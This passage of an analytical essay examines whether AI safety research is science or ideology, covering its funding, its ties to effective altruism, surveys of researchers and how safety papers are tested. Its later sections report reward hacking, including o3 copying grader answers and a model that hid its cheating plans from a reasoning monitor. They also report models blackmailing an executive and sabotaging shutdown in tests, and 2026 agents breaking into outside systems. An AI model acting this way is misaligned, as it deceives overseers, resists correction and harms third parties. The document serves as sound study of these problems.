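| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn | 144 |
| ARIA, a British government research agency | 74 |
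| Future of Life Institute | 39 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 37 |
| US government bodies | 40 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 20 |
| FTX Future Fund | 19 |
| European AI Office | 10 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies | 9 |
| Six smaller donors and funds | 27 |

Governments account for about US$339 million of this, or 44 per cent. According to the dataset, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may be true of recent years, but several of the government figures are budgets announced for four or five years ahead, while most of the philanthropic figures are grants already made. The itemised list also misses many of Open Philanthropy's grants. The annual totals for Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants add up to about US$305 million, and using that figure would lower the governments' share to about 38 per cent.

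AI safety funding has changed greatly since 2020. Until then, nearly all the money was philanthropic, and Open Philanthropy was the dominant donor. Its spending on technical safety rose from US$1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of US$81.7 million in 2021. Most of its 2017 total was a US$30 million grant to OpenAI. Dario Amodei was then working at OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

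Open Philanthropy gives most of its money to causes other than AI. It has directed more than US$4 billion to all its causes, with the largest share going to global health, according to The Independent's article on its co-founder Cari Tuna. Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, supply most of the money. But a grant from them can decide whether a small AI safety organisation exists. Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work out of an AI system that may be trying to deceive its users, received US$25 million from Open Philanthropy in its first three years.

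The philanthropic money strongly supports the critics' case for continuity. Every charitable donor in the table except Schmidt Sciences, founded by a former head of Google and his wife, belongs to effective altruism or has long-standing ties to it or to the rationalists. Those others gave about US$405 million, which is 98 per cent of the charitable money and 53 per cent of the total. The figure is a little too high because it includes all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, some of which support work on other risks. Even so, someone who wanted a charitable grant for AI safety in the past ten years almost always had to convince people from this network.

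FTX's collapse showed how exposed this made the field. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave named AI safety projects US$18.7 million in about six months of 2022, and perhaps US$32 million in all. When the exchange failed that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. The field kept growing, partly because Open Philanthropy and Tallinn continued to give and partly because ChatGPT's release the same month soon led governments to get involved.

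Governments sometimes appoint people with existing ties to the field to lead the AI safety work they fund. The UK set up its institute in 2023 with £100 million and made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, its first chair. The US government made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its own institute in 2024. Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had once advised Open Philanthropy. VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency opposed the appointment because of his links with effective altruism. It would have been hard to find a more experienced candidate without such links, because effective altruists had paid for so much of the earlier research.

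Governments, however, have their own reasons for funding AI safety work. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments wanted to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and neither was trying to bring about a posthuman future. They would probably still want to know this even if every effective altruist on staff resigned.

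### How many people work on it

A 2025 estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum put the field at about 1,100 full-time staff, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. The author reached both figures by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each worked on AI safety.

Some of the guesses are rough. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research competitions, appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A Cambridge institute is listed with 25 staff, but one of its members commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The policy list also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which most people would count as AI ethics organisations. AI Now has criticised the whole idea of AGI, so it would be odd to trace its staff's views back to the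 Extropians.

MIRI, the oldest AI safety organisation discussed here, has five people on the list. University groups, including teams at Berkeley, MIT and Peking University, have about 130. Government bodies have a similar number, including 75 at the British institute. Most of the people listed therefore do not work for organisations that the early rationalists founded, though the counts don't show what they believe.

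A university researcher in technical safety objected in the comments that the list covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many academics study the same problems under another name. The growth in papers suggests the objection is right. The 323-event dataset's author also searched a large preprint archive for safety-specific phrases, counting each paper once. Matching papers rose roughly ninefold, from 427 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025, while the estimate of technical staff only doubled over the same period. Some of the difference must come from authors adopting a fashionable phrase, but it is hard to explain the rest unless many people work outside the listed organisations.

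Safety staff at companies are even harder to count. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on the ordinary task of adjusting a model's behaviour through training. Adding them would nearly double the technical total, but whether they belong there is debatable, because the same work makes a chatbot both safer and easier to sell. Arb Research also estimated that safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them. Coefficient Giving paid for the review. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so these figures are informed guesses.

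The case for continuity is stronger for how people enter the field. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, grew out of a student initiative on existential risk at Stanford and has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. It has trained several hundred people and says most of them stayed in AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs popular introductory courses, began as a project of effective altruists in Cambridge. 80,000 Hours has for years advised its readers to consider working on AI risk.

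A student who takes the introductory course, wins a place at MATS and then gets a grant may deal with effective altruists at every stage without ever deciding to become one. She will learn which problems they think are important and meet the people who hire. It is more plausible that a movement shapes a field this way than by passing down a creed. This also differs from Torres's account, because the student need not want to settle space.

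No good survey seems to have measured what share of safety researchers consider themselves effective altruists, so nobody can say whether it is a quarter or three quarters. Such a survey would need a list of researchers that was not drawn from the community's own forums, but the best existing lists come from there.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Torres told Religion News Service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". Much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and their first investors came largely from effective altruist circles. Tallinn led the first funding round, of US$124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the second, of US$580 million. The other investors Anthropic named for that round included Tallinn, Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research,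 a foundation with roots in effective altruism.

Religion News Service also names Karnofsky as an early backer. He does not appear among the investors that Anthropic listed for the second round or in the usual accounts of the first, so this may be a mistake. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Fortune (2025) reported that he joined the company in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy. Anthropic had not announced the appointment, and Fortune learned of it after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

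Anthropic has other public ties to effective altruism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Both facts come from *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Anthropic also has a trust that can choose directors. In early 2025, one of the trust's three members ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the other two had worked for or received money from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded.

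Anthropic's leaders distance the company from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to William MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was not a theme of the organisation.

Some effective altruists found these answers absurd. One listed the connections on the Effective Altruism Forum and argued that the company should admit that the movement's principles motivate many of its staff. In a later interview, Amodei compared the relationship to sharing some of a political party's ideas without joining it. That fits the known facts much better than her first answer, since the Amodeis gave to GiveWell in their twenties but have never publicly called themselves effective altruists. Bankman-Fried's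 fraud had made that label embarrassing, which gave the company an obvious reason to play it down.

Torres's description fits the staff as a whole less well. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic employs thousands of people, so the great majority did not register. The Financial Times later counted more than 60 current and former employees who had taken the 10 per cent pledge, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS. People can take the pledge without saying where they work, so the real number is probably higher.

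In what seems a fair summary, an employee who is an effective altruist wrote on the forum that Anthropic has far more of the movement's character than almost any other large company, but far less than an actual effective altruist organisation. The employee added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists. Many of them think a company that fears advanced AI should not be racing to build it.

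Anthropic's early investors also matter less than they did. FTX's administrators sold its stake in the company in 2024 to repay the exchange's customers. Arb Research's list of Anthropic's funders now consists of firms such as Amazon, Google, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, which expect a return. Torres is right about who founded Anthropic and who first funded it, but calling it an effective altruist company today leaves out most of its owners and workers.

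Anthropic's founders could nevertheless give the movement more power over AI safety than it has ever had. All seven have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued that promise at US$112 billion. One per cent of that would exceed all the itemised grants in the 323-event dataset combined. The promises are voluntary, the share price fell soon after the listing, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety rather than to other causes, such as malaria nets. Even a small part of it could quickly reverse the recent shift towards government funding.

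### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton and Bengio are the best-known people from outside these movements who fear AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Both were working on neural networks before the Extropians list existed, so neither needed Yudkowsky or Bostrom to get interested in AI.

Hinton had heard the arguments. In 2015 he told The New Yorker, for a profile of Bostrom, that he did not expect machines to match human intelligence before 2070. He was pessimistic about how governments would use the technology but saw no urgent danger from the machines themselves. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, and explained that he had changed his mind about how digital systems compare with brains.

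Hinton's reasoning was technical. A thousand copies of the same neural network can each learn from different data and then combine what they have learned, because their internal settings can be copied exactly. People can only share knowledge slowly, by talking or writing. Hinton noticed that large language models contained far more knowledge than any person, although they had far fewer connections than a human brain. He inferred that their way of learning might be better than ours. This argument does not depend on any view about eugenics or on a desire to live for ever.

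Bengio's route was less independent, since the argument reached him partly through people who knew the rationalists' work. He has written that his students had raised these risks with him for years, and that he had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the subject, but had not taken the danger seriously enough. Trying ChatGPT for himself persuaded him. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might be a few years or decades away.

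Both men then joined institutions that the older network had helped to build. They signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Future of Life Institute and Tallinn were among the first donors to LawZero, the research non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025. Gebru can point to this as the alliance she describes between machine-learning researchers and the older movements. Her description of how the field is organised is reasonable, but it does not explain why Hinton and Bengio became afraid, because both had known of the people in those movements for years without joining them.

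Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's expertise does not prove them right about the risk of extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and knows the same facts about neural networks, thinks such fears are badly mistaken. We also can't infer much from two famous converts about the views of the tens of thousands of other researchers who publish on AI.

### What surveys of researchers found

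AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences how likely advanced AI is to lead to a very bad outcome. The table compares its results with those of two other surveys. One covered researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent the other to people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

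| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Median again 5%; 48% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a chance of at least 10% of extinction or something as bad |
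| Language researchers, 2022 | 327 regular authors | About 5% | 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | 38% | Median 30% chance that AI will ruin much of the future's value by not doing what its operators intended |

AI Impacts is not a neutral party, since it was a MIRI project for years and effective altruist donors have supported it. But it invited authors because they had published at mainstream conferences, and few of them are likely to have had any connection to effective altruism.

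The low response rates are a bigger worry, because people who fear AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Suppose, as the worst case, that none of the 85 per cent who did not take the 2023 survey would have given extinction a chance of 10 per cent or more. Using the lower result of 38 per cent, about 6 per cent of all the invited authors would still have given it that chance. If the people who were asked that question were typical of all 2,778 respondents, that is roughly a thousand researchers, more than the 600 or so technical staff in the 2025 count of the whole field.

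The exact numbers in these surveys of AI researchers are not very reliable. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked one group about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group was asked only about cases where people could not control the AI, and gave a median of 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, so it is clear that many respondents were guessing. The surveys are better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

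Bensinger's respondents gave a much higher figure than the conference authors. He asked about a wider range of bad outcomes, and only 44 people answered, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People who think the danger is large are more likely to take a job reducing it, and they then work with colleagues who agree.

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides rare evidence of ties to the movement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which effective altruist donors also fund, recruited 169 people, about half of them experts on various global risks and half "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters. About four in ten of the experts who answered a later question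 had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with about one in ten of the superforecasters. The organisers had found many of the experts through such networks, so this does not show that attending meetings made them more worried. It does suggest that readers should be careful when a panel of existential risk experts agrees that the risk is high.

In a 2025 survey of 111 experts, Severin Field looked more directly at why they disagree. He found that they fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that avoiding being switched off and gathering resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Bostrom made the term popular, and anyone who has spent much time on LessWrong will know it. The experts who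 knew least about such concepts tended to be the least concerned.

A safety researcher would say that people worry more once they understand the argument, while a critic would say that the people who learn the community's vocabulary are those who already share its outlook. Field's results fit both explanations. But 78 per cent of the experts he surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if everyone who knew the term agreed, at least 57 per cent of the sample must have agreed without having heard of it.

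## What AI safety researchers publish and how they test it

Thousands of researchers can share a worry without having good evidence for it, so surveys of their opinions cannot settle whether AI safety is a science or an ideology. The field's published work is better evidence. If it is a science, it should pass four tests:

1. Researchers make claims that could turn out to be false.
2. People outside the community review the work.
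3. Groups with other interests repeat the experiments and get similar results.
4. Researchers change their views or plans when results go against them.

A field may pass all four tests even if people chose its subject for ideological reasons. Governments funded much of twentieth-century physics because they wanted weapons, and the physics was still sound.

### What safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what peer-reviewed safety research covers. They searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers this way, kept 383, and sorted those into eight kinds of risk.

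The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system that worked in the laboratory fail in use. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior" and included the papers closest to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's concerns, including work on machines that resist correction and a few papers on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of older engineering work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power.

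Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search terms helped produce this result. "Robust" is a common machine learning term for coping with bad data, so a search for it will find many papers on bad data, whether or not their authors consider themselves safety researchers. The review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, along with most unreviewed papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps, but they matter a lot here because the people Torres writes about publish much of their work in those places. The review shows that plenty of safety engineering has little to do with the TESCREAL movements, but it cannot show that people in those movements are doing that engineering.

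In a follow-up study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and from organisations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Redwood Research and Anthropic, bringing the total to 1,780 safety papers. They compared these with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety papers still dealt most often with ordinary technical faults, such as poor design choices and misleading benchmarks. But some subjects, including AI that improves itself and AI agents that collude, appeared almost only in the safety papers. Ethics papers had their own subjects, such as using algorithms to manage workers. Both fields studied unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and models that nobody can interpret.

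The language of the safety papers has also grown closer to that of the average ethics paper over the years. That could mean the two fields are converging, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. One of the two researchers classified all 3,550 papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so the study shows what researchers say they work on but not why they chose it.

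Any count of AI safety research depends on what "AI safety" means. The simplest definition covers every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including Gebru's research on biased algorithms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but at odds with the way many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. That gives some support to the critics' suspicion that the community's work is narrower than its name suggests.

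### How far safety and ethics authors work apart

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who co-authors papers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Their map of collaborations includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

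They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side. If the authors who wrote on only one subject had paired up at random, the figure would have been about half, so chance does not explain the separation.

But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had written on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for safety researchers, ethics researchers and everyone combined are consistent with a count of only two groups, so they seem to have either left out the authors who had written on both or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1 per cent figure applies to fewer than half of the people in the network.

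Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a few well-connected authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected people. Then they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and measured again, to see what the same network would look like without a divide.

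| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the concentration remains after shuffling, because a few busy people connect almost any scientific field. The last row is better evidence of a divide, but the divide it shows is moderate.

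Nine of the 12 conferences in these data cover machine learning or language technology in general, and most of their reviewers presumably have no stake in AI safety. Many of the safety papers must therefore have satisfied outside reviewers, though the keyword search probably also picked up some work that its authors wouldn't call AI safety.

### Forums, prizes and unreviewed papers

The AI safety researchers who worry most about extinction rely less on outside reviewers than the rest of the field does. In 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and new results often appear first on a company's website or a forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its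 strengths. They have a practical reason not to wait for journals, since a model can be obsolete before a paper about it comes out.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) describe how the AI safety community shapes its members' judgement. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and study its forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

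One argument begins with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university group, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. If a paper's argument has a flaw that people in this circle tend to miss, she will probably miss it too.

Funders take part in this research partly by offering prizes. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered prizes of between US$15,000 and US$1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about AI, but FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023 and received 135 entries. Critics can fairly object that when a funder sets the question, judges the answers and pays many of the field's salaries, people learn which arguments it finds persuasive.

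However, Open Philanthropy also gave US$75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters estimated a far lower risk of extinction from AI than the experts did. This suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't only looking for research that agreed with it.

Some effective altruists are uneasy about doing without peer review. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many communities have tried to design good ways of finding the truth together, and nearly every academic discipline ended up with peer review. Forum comments can be expert, and they arrive much faster than a journal's reports. But most commenters share the author's outlook, so the lack of outside review is one of the field's main weaknesses.

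### Reward hacking, from a 1983 program to current models

Reward hacking happens when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Roytburg and Miller connect the idea to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, as one would expect from the TESCREAL history.

Computer scientists had encountered the problem much earlier. In 1983 Douglas Lenat described Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and scored each one for usefulness. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Economists already knew a human version of the problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them as targets.

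"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that modern machine learning systems might get their rewards in unintended ways, as a cleaning robot might by hiding a mess. A real example followed within months, when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, the program drove in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It scored about 20 per cent higher than human players.

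An anecdote like this shows that the problem exists but not when to expect it. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the problem in language models. Companies often train these models with a "reward model", a second system that predicts which answers people will prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so it can rate an answer more highly than a person would.

Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and his colleagues used one large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated many answers to each question and picked the one that a smaller model liked best. If *d* measures how far this selection has moved the answers away from the original model's usual ones, the improvement according to the stand-in followed a simple formula:

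R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is how quickly the answers improve at first, and β is how quickly the smaller model's mistakes begin to matter. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score rises until *d* reaches 5, and by 10 it has lost all the improvement. The smaller model's score keeps rising even as the true score falls, so someone who looked only at the smaller model's score would miss the decline.

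Gao and his colleagues worked out the formula by choosing from up to 1,000 answers, then checked that it still held for up to 60,000. The formula could easily have failed that check, so this safety claim clearly passes the first test.

More recent studies have tested finished products. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent on a larger set of mainly software tasks. When asked to write a faster program, o3 sometimes found and returned the answer that the grading software had already computed. METR suggested that the model cheated more on the research tasks because it could see all of the scoring code.

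Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried to stop a model from cheating. They used a second model to read its written reasoning, and penalised the first model whenever the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. OpenAI sells these models, so it presumably would have preferred the method to work.

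None of these steps requires a transhumanist premise. Lenat wanted a program that made discoveries, and METR wanted to know whether its test scores were meaningful. A researcher who thinks AGI is a fantasy could repeat every experiment and get the same results.

Any argument from a cheating coding assistant to human extinction also depends on three predictions about technology and institutions: that AI systems will become far more capable, that they will cheat in far more dangerous ways, and that nobody will stop them in time. A person can accept these predictions without wanting a posthuman future, but nobody has tested them the way Gao and his colleagues tested their formula.

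### Research on scheming models

The evidence is more disputed when researchers claim that a model is "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims that its developers would not approve of. In one Anthropic study, researchers gave models free access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and several models often tried to blackmail him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The experiment shows that models can resort to blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so in a real office.

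In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on AI safety, compared research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the ape researchers read meaning into gestures that the apes may have just copied from their trainers. Summerfield and his colleagues found similar faults in studies of scheming, including relying on striking anecdotes, running too few control experiments, and describing a model's output as if it revealed beliefs and desires.

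A dispute over shutdown tests shows how this criticism can improve the evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, reported that some models working through a set of maths problems had sabotaged a script that was about to switch them off, which sounds like self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a more mundane explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told a model plainly that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. Palisade then tested clearer instructions on more models and found that they usually reduced the resistance but did not always eliminate it.

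Safety researchers also publish failures. Arb Research lists a 2025 paper by Nanda's team at DeepMind whose title includes both "negative results" and a decision to do less research on sparse autoencoders. Many researchers had high hopes for these tools, which break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can read. The team found that a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. It passes the fourth test because it cut back on its own favourite method in response to such evidence.

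Company reports are harder to check. OpenAI publishes reports called "system cards" with its new models. These can run to 60 pages, and Arb Research notes that they contain a large share of the company's public safety work. The company decides which tests to run and which results to print, and no referee can insist on another experiment. Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests because the tests require versions of the model that only the company has.

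In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published what they found. As rivals, they had a reason to look for faults, but they sell similar products and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so the exercise was not a substitute for independent review.

### Whether the prediction of doom is testable

The critics' case is strongest against the field's most famous prediction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI aims very different from ours, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence.

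Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix lists real incidents as signs of "alien drives", including chatbots praising Hitler or cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human.

They also reject the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Evolution could influence human motives only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life. Training adjusts every connection in a model directly, so Barnett and colleagues think its results should be much easier to predict, just as a child's moral views are easier to predict if one knows the culture she grew up in.

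Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try, because nobody can correct a superintelligence that has gone wrong. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but are too weak to take over the world, and people could find and fix problems during that time. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot wipe out humanity.

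The critics' most damaging objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour in today's models as confirmation, but discount good behaviour because a model may only be playing a friendly role. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so the lack of examples today proves little. That reply is logically correct, but it also means that the prediction, in its strongest form, can't be tested while the answer would still be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares could say which results from weaker systems would make them less worried.

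Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, so they have an interest in the outcome. Although they are enthusiastic about the technology, they call the book's method closer to theology than science and its conclusion "eschatological", a comparison Gebru and Torres also make. They accept reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as plausible risks because both already occur in existing systems. They dispute one prediction and do not challenge most of the empirical research.

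### The International AI Safety Report

A large expert panel offers a more representative view than either side of that argument. The states that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser. The experts had full control over the content, so a government's support for the process does not mean it agrees with every finding.

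The panel accepted several claims that safety researchers had been making for years. It found that pre-release tests do not always predict how a model will behave in use, and that developers often withhold key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that models can adjust their behaviour to their surroundings, which makes safety tests harder to trust.

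The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that progress up to 2030 could slow down, level off or speed up. It treats loss of control as a serious possible danger but judges that existing systems lack the abilities this would require. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that everybody must stop.

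Bengio chairs the panel and is publicly alarmed about AI, so critics may suspect that he steered the panel's report, but it is surprisingly mild. It contains no promise of paradise and gives the impression that AI safety is a young field with poor measuring tools.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The panel published its findings in February 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

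These incidents confirm that agents can go well beyond their permissions and harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. They also suggest that the research on reward hacking addressed a real problem, because attacking another company to learn about a scoring system is a more serious version of o3 copying the grader's answer.

The incidents do not confirm that AI systems want to survive or to rule anyone. The agents were taking tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic said its own tests were badly configured, so human carelessness played a part. People did not permanently lose control. Yudkowsky can see the incidents as an early sign of what a stronger system would do, while Barnett can see them as the kind of mistake that engineers notice and correct. The incidents fit both theories, so they are poor evidence for choosing between them.

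Gebru could add that the companies did not know how to test these systems safely and had exposed other people to them. The incidents also show why company reports are not enough, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source.

### METR's limits and unscoped systems

METR's measurements can be used to check Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can properly test a system with no defined task. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

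METR's difficulty arises because its tasks are too short for the strongest models, not for the reason Gebru and Torres give. A chess program that beat every available opponent would be just as hard to measure, even though few systems have a better-defined task. METR could fix the problem by adding longer tasks, but this would be expensive because it would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. Gebru and Torres's objection would remain, because a time horizon measures how much a model can do, mostly in software, and not whether it is safe for all the other things people might use it for.

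METR's trouble does weaken the usual reply to them, that testers can still check for particular dangers, such as the ability to carry out a long cyberattack alone. To rule out that danger, testers need a rough upper limit on what a model can do, but a measurement of "at least 16 hours" gives only a lower limit.

Models that behave differently under test make this worse, whereas a lift carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching. But even products with a defined purpose can be designed to cheat tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made the company's diesel cars run more cleanly during them. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI developers could likewise monitor how their models behave in ordinary use, though harm may already have happened by then.

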